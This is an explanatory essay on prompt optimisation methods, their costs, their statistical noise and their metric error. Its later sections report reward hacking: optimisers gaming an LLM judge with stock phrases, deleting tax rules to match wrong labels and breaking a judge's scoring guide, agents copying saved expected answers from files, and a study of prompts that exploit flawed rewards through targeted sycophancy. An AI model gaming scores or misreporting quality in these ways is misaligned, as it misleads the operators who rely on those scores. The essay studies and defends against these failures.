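Chen designed Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), the plain optimiser that tied with GEPA, to find out how much of an optimiser's gain comes from just writing many prompts and keeping the best. DCPS gives its proposer a few solved examples but never errors, scores or earlier prompts. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with GPT-4.1 mini as both proposer and task model.

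| Benchmark | Seed | GEPA | DCPS | GEPA rollouts | DCPS rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

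The average API bill, including the final test, was $7.70 for DCPS and $11.34 for GEPA. MIPROv2 cost $10.84 and averaged only 56.85%. On Qwen3 8B, DCPS averaged 62.05% and GEPA 62.46%.

Two-thirds of DCPS's rollouts went to HoVer. Chen first ran DCPS on HoVer with 620 rollouts, and it scored 45.7%, so Chen extended the search to roughly as many rollouts as GEPA used. With the shorter HoVer search, DCPS would have averaged 59.6% across the benchmarks with about 690 rollouts per benchmark. It would have achieved 86% of GEPA's gain over the seed prompts with 17% of GEPA's rollouts, which is probably the more useful result for a company with a small budget.

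GEPA kept its lead on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math. When Chen gave DCPS 6,120 rollouts on HotpotQA, it reached 63.7% on GPT-4.1 mini, still slightly behind GEPA, and didn't improve on Qwen3 8B. On LiveBench-Math, a longer search lowered DCPS's test accuracy. GEPA's proposer reads traces, which may help on these tasks. But GEPA also selects prompts differently from DCPS, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

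Each of these scores comes from a single run, and the exact tie is partly luck. GEPA's developers report an average of 65.2% for the same optimiser, model and benchmarks, four points above Chen's figure, and 59.3% on AIME, where Chen reports 48.0%. DCPS would have lost against those figures. The audit is good evidence that a plain search captures most of the gain, but weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

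Chen also ran a more tightly controlled comparison on StablePrompt, which trains its proposer by reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer made almost no difference on two groups of classification tasks (77.1% against 76.7%, and 57.2% against 57.6%). Training helped by 1.8 points on exam questions, 2.3 on open-ended generation and 4.4 on inferring instructions from examples. On the last of these, the frozen version matched the trained one when given 100 passes through the data instead of 30. A classification run cost $1.35 to $1.93 with the frozen proposer and $4.76 to $5.96 with training. The frozen version took slightly longer but could run on a much cheaper GPU.

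### The running cost of a longer prompt

The operator pays for the search once but pays for the prompt's tokens on every request. In Chen's GPT-4.1 mini experiments, DCPS's prompts were 227 to 591 tokens long, shorter than GEPA's and MIPROv2's on every benchmark. On PUPA, the privacy task, DCPS's prompts had 270 tokens and GEPA's had 1,180.

Chen's bills imply a price of $0.40 per million input tokens. At that price, a million requests cost $472 for GEPA's PUPA prompts and $108 for DCPS's, a difference of $364. Caching would reduce the difference, because the provider stores the processed opening of a prompt and charges less to reuse it. If cached tokens cost a quarter of the normal price and every request used the cache, the costs would be $118 and $27, a difference of $91.

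The average GEPA search cost $3.64 more than the average DCPS search. Without caching, GEPA's longer PUPA prompts cost another $3.64 after only 10,000 requests. They also scored four points lower than DCPS's. Chen found that they included exceptions from the training examples that didn't apply to the test requests, while DCPS's redaction prompt stated one general rule.

A long prompt can still be good value. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts had 2,105 tokens and DCPS's had 591, and the extra length adds about 61 cents per thousand questions. GEPA also scored six points higher, or about 60 more correct answers per thousand, so each additional correct answer costs about one cent.

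### Reinforcement learning on the task model or the proposer

An operator with access to the weights could train the task model instead. *GEPA* compares its optimiser with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to each question and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. On Qwen3 8B, GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark and raised the average score from 45.2% to 48.9%. GEPA used an average of 3,936 rollouts and reached 54.9%. It scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, with margins from 0.7 points on LiveBench-Math to 19.0 on HotpotQA. On AIME, GRPO scored 38.0% and GEPA 32.0%.

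The largest reduction in rollouts was on IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, about 35 times fewer than GRPO used. That prompt scored only 1.7 points above the seed prompt, though GRPO scored slightly below the seed.

These results favour prompt search when rollouts are scarce. They don't show which method would do better with a large budget, because the GRPO runs stopped at 24,000 rollouts and other projects have used hundreds of thousands. Most of these runs also trained only a small set of added weights, although training all the weights left a similar gap on a version of HoVer.

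Reinforcement learning can also train the proposer, which requires access to the proposer's weights but not the task model's. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that writes prompts for an unchanged agent with search tools. The trained proposer raised the share of relevant documents found on HoVer by 7.3 points and the answer score on HotpotQA by 11.0, but it helped little on GSM8K. It also improved more with additional rollouts than reflective search did. This method is therefore an option for a company that has a black-box task model, a large rollout budget and the ability to train an open proposer.

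Prompt optimisation can take a lot of computing. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter proposer on four H100 GPUs, and collecting the scores for one training step took about 1,400 seconds. In their tests, both this training and GEPA improved results on IFBench but not on AIME, where the candidate prompts differed too little for either method to help.

### How often a search beats the original prompt

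The most discouraging evidence comes from *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six optimisers three times each on four tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below the unoptimised one. On one task, however, all six optimisers improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. If none of the 18 runs on that task scored below the unoptimised prompt, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks did.

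If optimisation had no effect, noise alone would put about half of the new prompts below the old one, so a failure rate near one half doesn't mean that half the searches did serious damage. The results for Amazon's Nova Lite fit this reading fairly well. Of 24 average scores, 14 were below the unoptimised prompt's score, seven were above it and three were equal. Most differences were under two points. The largest loss was 4.4 points and the largest gain was 2.1.

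Zhang and colleagues conclude that a search helps when the model can produce a useful output format but doesn't do so by default. The paper's second version adds the explanation that training models to follow instructions makes their outputs similar however the operator words the request, so rewording alone achieves little. The Nova Lite experiments covered APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, an optimiser in the style of DSPy (the framework that includes MIPROv2) and a new evolutionary method. They didn't include GEPA, ProTeGi or TextGrad, so the study offers little evidence about proposers that diagnose failed outputs.

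Gains were more consistent in other studies. In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) found that GEPA improved performance on all five single-agent tasks they tested. They then extended it to systems of several agents, optimising each agent's prompt in turn. Performance rose on seven of nine tasks when averaged over different ways of organising the agents. Results for individual systems ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16, and larger teams were harder to improve.

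The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting prompt. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, started from an instruction to think step by step, with which GPT-4.1 mini averaged 66.1% on six benchmarks. GEPA raised this to 67.7% using 6.5 million tokens per search, and MIPROv2 raised it to 67.2% using 10.5 million. Their own method sorts errors into categories and adds advice on the most common ones, without scoring a series of candidates. It reached 69.1% with 2.3 million tokens. These gains are far smaller than the 11 points that GEPA averaged in Chen's experiments, where more than 40% of the total gain came from HotpotQA and its strict rule about short answers.

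*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* tested an error-based optimiser on prompts that already specified the answer format. With GPT-4o mini, the optimiser averaged between 74.0% and 74.3% across six tasks, compared with 74.5% for the original prompts. Raising the number of labelled examples from 100 to 300 didn't help. Putting the examples in the prompt worked better, averaging 76.9% to 77.8%, but required sending at least 100 examples with every request. Retrieving the five most similar examples for each request averaged 75.8% to 78.3%. The differences between the leading methods on each task weren't statistically significant, but a company that already has labels should try retrieval before it pays for an optimisation run.

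These results support the idea that much of the gain comes from fixing the output format, though the studies also differ in their models, tasks and optimisers. Operators of current models may also see different gains from those published. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, noted that most studies had used small models or older ones such as GPT-3.5.

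### Tests to run before a search

Zhang and colleagues recommend a "headroom" test that costs about $5 and takes ten minutes. The operator generates 10 to 20 candidate prompts and compares the best one with the unoptimised prompt. If the best candidate scores less than two points higher, they advise keeping the original. If it gains more, the operator should look for a format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default.

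Two points is too low a threshold for a small validation set. Suppose the support company tests 20 prompts that are all exactly as good as its seed, and any two of them disagree on 10% of messages. On 50 messages, the best will score about six points above the seed by luck alone. The company would need about 440 messages to shrink this lead to two points. It would be cheaper to test the leading prompt and the seed again on new messages.

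Scoring 20 prompts on 50 messages takes 1,000 rollouts, about as many as Chen's whole DCPS search on HotpotQA. The headroom test is a small APE search, so the company can use any good prompt it finds. If it finds none, the result is harder to interpret, because all 20 general prompts might lack the rule that refund requests go to billing, which a proposer could add after reading a few errors.

Gao and colleagues offer a way to separate real differences between prompts from noise. If every candidate runs on the same examples, the expected variance of their scores splits into two parts:

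$$\text{variance of scores} = \text{variance between prompts} + \text{variance from random outputs}$$

The operator can estimate the last term by running each prompt several times on the same examples. Suppose the scores from repeated runs of one prompt on the company's 50 messages have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, then $2.8^2/3^2$, or 87%, of their variance is noise, and little of it reflects real differences between prompts that the search could use. If their standard deviation is 6 points, only 22% is noise. The test covers only those 50 messages, so a prompt that is really better on them may still be no better on others.

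The real differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller on AIME, where adding questions made them harder to detect because different prompts did better on different questions. Gao and colleagues therefore trained their proposer on the two AIME 2024 questions whose scores varied most between prompts, and the resulting prompt also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks. However, finding such questions can take more compute than the search. To measure the variance, they sampled 128 answers per question for each of 16 prompts, or 61,440 answers for AIME's 30 questions.

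For programs with several prompts, Zhang and colleagues propose an $80 test of whether the prompts need to be optimised together. For the company's two-step program, the test would run ten summary prompts and ten queue prompts in all 100 combinations on the same messages. If $\bar Y_{ij}$ is the average score of summary prompt $i$ with queue prompt $j$, $\bar Y_i$ and $\bar Y_j$ are the averages for each prompt across all its partners, and $\bar Y$ is the overall average, then the interaction is

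$$\bar Y_{ij} - \bar Y_i - \bar Y_j + \bar Y$$

Suppose the overall average is 80%, one summary prompt averages 83% and one queue prompt averages 84%. Together they should score 87% if their effects add up. If they score 92%, the interaction is five points. An analysis of variance compares the interactions across the whole grid with the leftover noise. The ratio, called $F$, is close to 1 if there are no real interactions. Zhang and colleagues found $F$ below 1 in every case, over 18,000 evaluations, and they advise optimising each prompt separately when this happens.

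The test could miss a single pair that works unusually well, because it averages over 81 independent interaction terms. It also covers only the prompts in the grid, and ten independently written versions of each prompt may not include a pair that depends on a shared detail. For example, a queue prompt that relies on a line saying "refund requested" works only with a summary prompt that produces one.

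### A break-even rule

The company should compare the value of the better answers with the cost of getting them. Let $F$ now stand for the fixed cost of labels, searches and staff time, and $N$ for the number of requests before the company has to optimise again. Let $g$ be the gain in true quality when a search succeeds, $v$ the value of one more correct answer, and $c$ the extra running cost per request. If a search succeeds with probability $q$ and the company keeps its seed prompt otherwise, optimisation pays on average when

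$$q\,N\,(g v - c) > F, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g > \frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{F}{qN} + c\right)$$

Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a month and expects its model to change after six months, so $N$ is 60,000. Its labels cost $170, three searches cost $30, and setup takes $300 of staff time, so $F$ is $500. Forwarding a misrouted message takes one minute, so $v$ is $0.50. The new prompt is 900 tokens longer, which adds $0.00036 per message. If the search is certain to succeed, it has to improve true quality by 1.7 points to break even. If it succeeds half the time, the gain has to be 3.4 points.

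The validation score is the wrong number to use for $g$. In the earlier example, a 14-point gain on validation was only a one-point gain in use. That gain is worth $278 over six months after paying for the extra tokens, so the company would lose $222.

The test set may also be too small to show whether a search has succeeded. If the old and new prompts disagree on 10% of messages, the measured gain on 100 test messages has a standard error of about 3.2 points, almost as large as the gain the company needs. Halving that error requires labelling 300 more messages, which raises $F$ to $800 and the required gain to 5.4 points.

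Later rounds are cheaper if the old validation labels still represent current messages. With 100 new test labels, three more searches and half the staff time, $F$ falls to $280 and the required gain at even odds falls to 1.9 points. Zhang and colleagues recommend budgeting for this as a recurring cost and repeating their tests after every model update. Choosing a replacement model can add searches. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues found that optimising the prompt for each model changed which models ranked highest, so a fair comparison of three possible replacements needs a search on each.

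These thresholds depend mostly on volume and on the cost of a mistake. If the company received a million messages a month, the required gain at even odds would be about 0.1 points, and about two-thirds of that would be needed to cover the cost of the longer prompt. A small company could also justify a search that fixed errors costing far more than a minute of staff time, such as fraud reports sent to the wrong queue.

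## When the score differs from the goal

Even with unlimited labelled messages from its live stream, the support company would still have metric error, the third bracketed term in the identity. This error was four points for the winning prompt, and it normally doesn't show up in test results because the test set is scored with the same metric as the search.

### A privacy score that allows leaks

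PUPA, the privacy task from several of the earlier comparisons, shows how a reasonable-looking formula can reward the wrong thing. The task comes from *PAPILLON* (2024). A trusted model receives a user's request, removes the private details, and sends the rewritten request to a more capable model run by someone else. It then writes the final answer from the original request and the outside model's reply. Mitra and Mahmud measure leakage as the share of listed private items, such as names, that still appear in the rewritten request. GPT-5 grades the quality of the final answer from 0 to 1. The score is

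$$\frac{\text{quality} + 1 - \text{leakage}}{2}$$

and a result counts as correct if it reaches 0.7.

A result therefore passes whenever leakage is at most quality minus 0.4. If a request contains ten private items and the answer has full quality, the result passes even when the rewritten request leaks six of them to the outside provider, and leaking none would not improve the score. But a perfectly redacted request fails if the answer's quality is below 0.4. Mitra and Mahmud's search raised the pass rate from 44.7% to 71.1% with GPT-4.1 mini, but the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the new prompt protected privacy better or just led to better answers.

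Suppose a search produces three prompts for the rewriting step. The last column of the table replaces the combined score with separate limits of at most 10% for leakage and at least 0.7 for quality.

| Prompt | Leakage on each request | Quality | Pass mark of 0.7 | Average score | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.0 on 95% of requests, 0.5 on the rest | 95% pass | 0.74 | 0% pass |
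| B | 20% | 1.0 on 90% of requests, 0.5 on the rest | 90% pass | 0.88 | 0% pass |
| C | 0% | 0.9 on 70% of requests, 0.3 on the rest | 70% pass | 0.86 | 70% pass |

The pass mark selects prompt A, which leaks the most. The average score selects B, because the formula lets a point of quality offset a point of leakage. The separate limits select C. An operator might still reject C because it answers 30% of requests poorly, but would then be deciding openly how much leakage to accept in return for better answers.

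The leakage limit has to apply to each request. If it applied only to the average, like the guard metric in *SPEAR*, a prompt could leak everything in one request out of ten and still meet a 10% limit. Counting items also gives a leaked password the same weight as a leaked first name.

When the limit is strict, a search gains more by exploiting the way the program measures leakage. Mitra and Mahmud's program looks for exact strings, and they note that it misses paraphrased or inferable information. If "Maria Lopez" is on the list, a rewritten request that mentions "M. Lopez, the only cardiologist in the village" counts as clean. *PAPILLON* instead used an LLM judge to detect leaks and checked it against people on 50 requests. In 71.4% of the cases where most participants disagreed with the judge, it had raised a false alarm by flagging a clean request. *PAPILLON* treats this as reassuring,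 since false alarms are safer than missed leaks. In a prompt search, though, the missed leaks matter more, because a prompt that produces them gets a higher score.

Some metrics leave leakage out altogether. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) used SIMBA to optimise prompts for a version of this task. The score covered the quality of the answer, whether the rewritten request was well formed, and an estimate of how many people the request could describe. It didn't count leaked items, which were measured only afterwards. The change in leakage varied by model, falling from 29.1% to 11.0% with Llama 3.2 3B but rising with Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen models. One explanation offered is that the estimate of how many people a request could describe hardly varied, so the search mostly rewarded answer quality.

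### Prompts written for the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong during several months of running prompt searches in production. Most of the work was checking contracts. In the compliance tests, human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke a policy, which passage was at fault, and why. The metric scored the agent on each of these separately, and an LLM judge compared the agent's reason with the reviewer's.

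The judge was too literal. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement, the agent because the contractor couldn't deliver revenue and the reviewer because such a target belongs in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. The optimiser exploited this by making the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

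The size of the jump is uncertain. The largest compliance suite has only 19 test cases, and no suite of 19 or fewer cases can produce both percentages. Wahi probably measured the two rates on different cases or pooled several suites. The direction is clear enough, though, and in terms of the identity, the whole gain was metric error. New test cases graded by the same judge would have confirmed the improvement.

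A company that uses an LLM judge to score drafted replies could have the same problem. If the judge gives higher scores to replies that apologise, a search may add "Begin by apologising to the customer", and the score will rise whether or not the reply solves the customer's problem. To check, the company can have a person grade replies from the seed prompt and the winning prompt to the same messages, without knowing which prompt produced which. If the judge's scores show a larger gain than the person's, the difference is the increase in metric error. With 50 messages, this check finds only large problems. If the judge and the person disagree about the change on one message in five, the standard error of that difference is about six points. A second LLM judge would be cheaper than a person, but it may also score apologies too highly.

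In another of Wahi's cases, the judge followed the labels correctly, but the labels were wrong. The program that loaded the reviewers' decisions labelled a clause compliant whenever a particular string was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement labelled this way lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the metric counted its answer as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to fix the supposed error.

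This is a worse outcome than in Melcer and colleagues' experiments, where wrong labels did little detectable harm. Most of their wrong answers were hard to reproduce with a general instruction, while the optimiser in Wahi's case could match the wrong labels by deleting a few rules. Labelling errors probably do the most damage when they follow a simple pattern. Some errors may also be deliberate. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that tampering with the feedback a search receives can make the resulting prompts less safe.

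The code around the judge can also corrupt the score. In an early prototype, Wahi's optimiser was revising a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. The optimiser replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge wrote prose without any ratings, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. The 3s were closer on average to the reference ratings than the judge's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search chose the broken prompt. A person discovered the problem during an audit.

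Some of the agents under test could open files, and they found saved results from earlier evaluations. They copied the expected answers and scored 100% on a suite of 47 contracts. Without file access, agents with the same instructions scored 68.1%. Wahi noticed because one badly written case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now plants impossible cases like this, called canaries, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent that cheated on only some of the cases could still avoid detection.

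### Tuning the judge

The obvious remedy is to improve the judge, which Wahi tried on the code ratings. After its prompt was tuned on 15 directories of code, the judge gave exactly the same rating as human engineers on 12 of them (80%). With the same prompt, it matched the reference ratings on 51.9% of the full suite of 54 directories. If it still matched on those 12, it matched on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

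Overfitting to 15 examples is one likely cause, but the source of the labels also changed. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model labelled the other 39. Wahi had tuned that model to within an average of 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings. The 51.9% therefore mostly measures agreement with another model, and some of the mismatches may be that model's errors.

Wahi also tested which changes to the judge's prompt helped. Agreement started at 46.3% and stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% through four rounds of stricter definitions, limits on the ratings for known defects, and extra checking steps. Wahi then had the judge write its reasons before its rating instead of after, without changing the scoring guide, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Similarly, moving the answer field after the working in the GSM8K prompt fixed most of the errors. The evidence for Wahi's change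 is weaker because it comes from a single run, in which the judge agreed on only five more directories than before the change and three more than at the start.

A judge can agree fairly well with people on average and still be easy to exploit. The human expert gave 1 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory under sustained load, but Wahi's judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional style. If errors like this were random, they would tend not to favour any particular prompt. But if a judge consistently favours tidy code, an optimiser can raise the score by asking for tidy code, whether or not the code works.

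### Checks that a model can't overrule

Wahi's later system doesn't let the judge make the final decision. One model diagnoses failures and a second drafts an edit. Ordinary code then rejects edits that are too large, add too many examples, tell the agent to read files or run commands, or break the required output format. A third model reviews the remaining edits but can't overrule the code's rejections. If it approves an edit, the program runs the new prompt and keeps it only if the training score doesn't fall.

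These safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. In six of the 13, the reviewing model had approved an edit that then lowered the score. The total of 13 may slightly overstate what the automatic checks caught, because it includes the placeholder prompt, which Wahi elsewhere says a human audit caught.

The safeguards are good at catching broken formats, copied examples and attempts to read answers, but they are much weaker against edits like the one that added terms the judge rewarded. That edit was well formed and raised the score, so only the reviewing model might have caught it. Wahi lists no mechanical fix for a judge that requires particular phrases. All of this evidence comes from one organisation and one family of models, and Wahi recorded the failures while doing other work, so the evidence doesn't show how common they are.

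### Weights, selection and prompts compared

A flawed metric can mislead any method that tries to maximise it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three such methods: training a model's weights, generating several answers and returning the one with the highest score, and rewriting the prompt. Its framework builds on the Proxy Compression Hypothesis from *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). According to this hypothesis, a metric compresses a complicated goal into a limited signal, and optimisation then amplifies whatever the metric left out or valued wrongly.

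Of the three methods, training produces new weights, which affect every later answer and are hard to interpret. Selection leaves the model unchanged but requires it to generate extra answers for each request. Prompt optimisation produces a new prompt, which also affects every later answer, but people can read it, compare it with the old prompt and switch back.

Wahi gives a limit on how much metric error can grow. Let $E_0$ be the original system's metric error, meaning its average score minus its average true quality, and let $E$ be the error after optimisation. Let $d$ be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. If the errors on individual answers lie within a range of width $M$, then

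$$|E - E_0| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

A system that changes its answers very little therefore can't add much metric error. Earlier work showed that $d$ is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ when the system selects the best of $n$ answers. Suppose the metric can overrate an answer by up to one point and never underrates one, so $M = 1$. Choosing the better of two answers can then add at most 0.31 to the metric error. For the best of 16, the limit is 0.96, which is almost the full point, so it rules out very little.

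The size of a prompt edit sets no similar limit. The model reads the prompt before every answer, so one changed line can affect every input. How much it affects them depends on how the model has learned to respond to those words. If the support company adds "When in doubt, choose billing", those five words could move a large share of its messages to another queue, while adding 300 words about the company's history might move none.

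In Wahi's production work, an agent got stuck on four cases because its prompt told it to read a file that it had no tool to open. The optimiser added an instruction further down to skip such steps, which fixed two of the cases. It then moved that instruction above the original command and reworded it to say that it took priority, after which all four worked. In another search, an edit that the reviewing model had approved cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

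Limiting the length of edits is still useful because it makes a prompt easier to review and leaves less room for memorised answers. But it doesn't control $d$, which an operator usually can't calculate for a black-box model because it requires the probabilities of whole answers. The operator can instead run the old and new prompts on a fixed set of unlabelled messages and count how many answers change. This measures how much the behaviour has changed, but not whether it has improved.

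A small change in behaviour can also be worse than a large one. For example, a system might give three answers equally often, all worthless, while the metric wrongly gives full marks to the second. A large shift towards the first answer ($d = 0.28$) lowers the metric error, but a much smaller shift that raises the second answer's probability from 33% to 40% ($d = 0.013$) increases it.

Wahi illustrates this with a larger example that has five possible answers and represents each method with a simple formula. Training can change the answers' probabilities freely, and selection picks the best of up to 4,096 answers. Prompting can shift the probabilities only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The table gives true quality at each method's strongest setting, from a starting value of 0.31. The training and selection figures in the last column can also be calculated from Wahi's specification.

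| Method | Metric overrates two rare, poor answers | Metric overrates the commonest, worthless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Prompting can shift a model's answers only so far, so it can't make the model give overrated answers all the time if they are rare to begin with. This limit hardly helps when the overrated answer is already common. The example shows that the ranking of the methods depends on where the metric's errors are. It can't show which method is safest in practice, because its formulas are much simpler than real prompting or training.

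If the support company's metric overrates something the task model already does often, such as sending fraud reports to billing, a short prompt edit could make the model do it almost every time. If the metric overrates something the model rarely does, that error would be harder to exploit through the prompt, unless a proposer described the behaviour in an instruction.

Applications often combine these methods, which can amplify a flaw in the score. Suppose a new prompt raises the probability of an overrated answer from 1% to 10%, and the application returns the highest-scoring of eight answers. If the overrated answer always gets the top score, users will see it 57% of the time, compared with 8% under the old prompt. Testing the prompt on single answers would miss most of this increase.

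### Exploits written in plain English

Reward hacking could be easier to find in an optimised prompt because people can read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, using three tasks they built with deliberately flawed rewards. For each task, they optimised a system prompt with GEPA and separately trained models by reinforcement learning (RL).

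- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions include a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint if there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show whether each user trusts AI advice uncritically. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users.
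- In Word Chain, the model links words through familiar phrases, such as "rock and roll" followed by "roll the dice". It then has to criticise its own work. An LLM grader reads the criticism and may reject links that the model admits are weak, so the reward favours confidence.

Biddulph and Carroll checked whether each optimised prompt described the exploit, and whether the RL-trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning. They compared prompts and models that exploited the reward about equally often. Among prompts that led to frequent exploitation, "a significant majority" described the strategy. On all three tasks, the RL-trained models mentioned it less consistently.

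The difference was especially clear in Targeted Sycophancy. One optimised prompt told the model to check its notes on the user. If the user consulted professionals or checked facts, the model should treat the user's suspicion as a delusion. If the user followed advice without review, the model should confirm the suspicion as "objectively true". The RL-trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe what they were telling the user, but they very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting and sceptical users differently.

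The comparison favours prompts in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it in writing, so the exploit was likely to be missing from the written reasoning. The strategy also has to appear only once in a prompt, but in a model's reasoning it has to appear again for each answer. The second difference is still an advantage for an operator, because one prompt is much easier to review than thousands of answers.

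Biddulph and Carroll then tried "sanitising" the prompts by having a language model remove the passages that described the exploit. This generally made exploitation less frequent, lowered the flawed reward and raised true performance. Legitimate advice that the search had found, such as how to structure an answer, could still help. Deleting an exploit from a trained model's weights would be much harder, because nobody knows which numbers to change.

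Reading the prompt can also help developers fix the metric. If an optimised prompt for Hinted MMLU includes an instruction to look for hints, developers know to remove the hints from their data. In Word Chain, they could hide the model's comments from the grader. Fixing the metric is usually better than only editing the prompt, because another search with the same metric may find the exploit again.

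The method can miss exploits that the task model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-criticism even before optimisation. The search therefore didn't need to add an instruction to omit it, and the optimised prompt wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Biddulph and Carroll fixed the test by asking more firmly for criticism, so that the model included it from the start. The support company's task model may already use exploits, so the company would also have to check the seed prompt's outputs.

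Harmless-looking text that remains in a prompt after sanitisation can also sustain an exploit. In a version of the hint task, the hint was a fake grading script containing the wrong answer. One sanitised prompt still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a leftover request for words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' false beliefs with pseudoscience. Leftover worked examples could have the same effect. In these cases exploitation was lower than with the full prompt but didn't disappear, so the operator needs to test the sanitised prompt as well as read it.

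Biddulph and Carroll had designed the exploits themselves, so they knew what to look for. Wahi's vocabulary prompt would be harder to recognise as an exploit, because an instruction to use the standard compliance terms looks like sensible style advice unless the reader knows about the judge's preference. The missing tax rules would be harder still to notice, because the final prompt doesn't show what the optimiser deleted. Comparing the final prompt with the seed prompt line by line would help.

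In two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as RL training did. Showing GEPA examples of the RL-trained model's answers narrowed the gap, even without its reasoning. Since the rewards were flawed, a lower reward is partly good news. But it also means an optimised prompt may describe only some of the exploits that RL would find with the same reward, so developers can't treat it as a complete list.

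## How much control an optimised prompt gives over a deployed model

Even with a perfect metric, the support company would have only partial control over its model. Some behaviours may be impossible to produce with any prompt, and a prompt that usually works can still fail. The model's behaviour also depends on customers' messages and whatever else is in its input, which can counteract the system prompt.

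### Which behaviours a prompt can produce

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, every word-piece draws information from the others in proportions called attention weights. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out how these weights change when something is placed in front of the input. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ originally gives to position $j$, and $t_i$ the layer's output at position $i$. If a prefix one piece long takes a share $a_i$ of the attention, the new values are

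$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = (1-a_i)\,t_i + a_i v$$

where the vector $v$ depends only on the prefix. If "refund" used to get three times as much attention as "parcel", it still does. The prefix can only pull the layer's output towards $v$, whereas training the weights can change which words the layer attends to. A longer prefix can pull in more directions.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers. Their prefixes were trained strings of numbers, which can do anything a written prompt can and more. One model had learned to sort digits in ascending order. No prefix made it sort them in descending order, while retraining all its weights gave 85% accuracy. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting either way, adding one and adding two) and picked among them at random. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger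 model trained on the same tasks, a prefix could combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on counting how often each digit occurs. In a similar model, a small weight update with as many trained numbers as the prefix reached 92% on that task.

These results suggest that a prompt can select and combine skills but can't add a missing one. But the strict limit applies to a single layer. In a deeper model, the altered output feeds the next layer, so a prompt can change attention there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large models, with longer prefixes changing them more. Petrov and colleagues later showed that a transformer with suitable weights could approximate any function from one sequence to another, given the right prefix. What a prompt can do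 therefore depends on what the model has already learned, which for a frontier model is far more than how to sort digits.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a trained model as a Bayesian predictor. It starts with all the tasks in its training data as possibilities and narrows them down as it reads, so a prompt works as evidence about which task this is. Suppose the training data were flips of coins with every possible bias. A prompt with 20 heads and 80 tails would make the model expect about 20% heads. But no sequence of flips could make an ideal predictor believe that the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and nothing in between, because the probabilities it assigns to the possible biases always have a single peak. Producing that belief would require changing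 the weights.

### One prompt for every input

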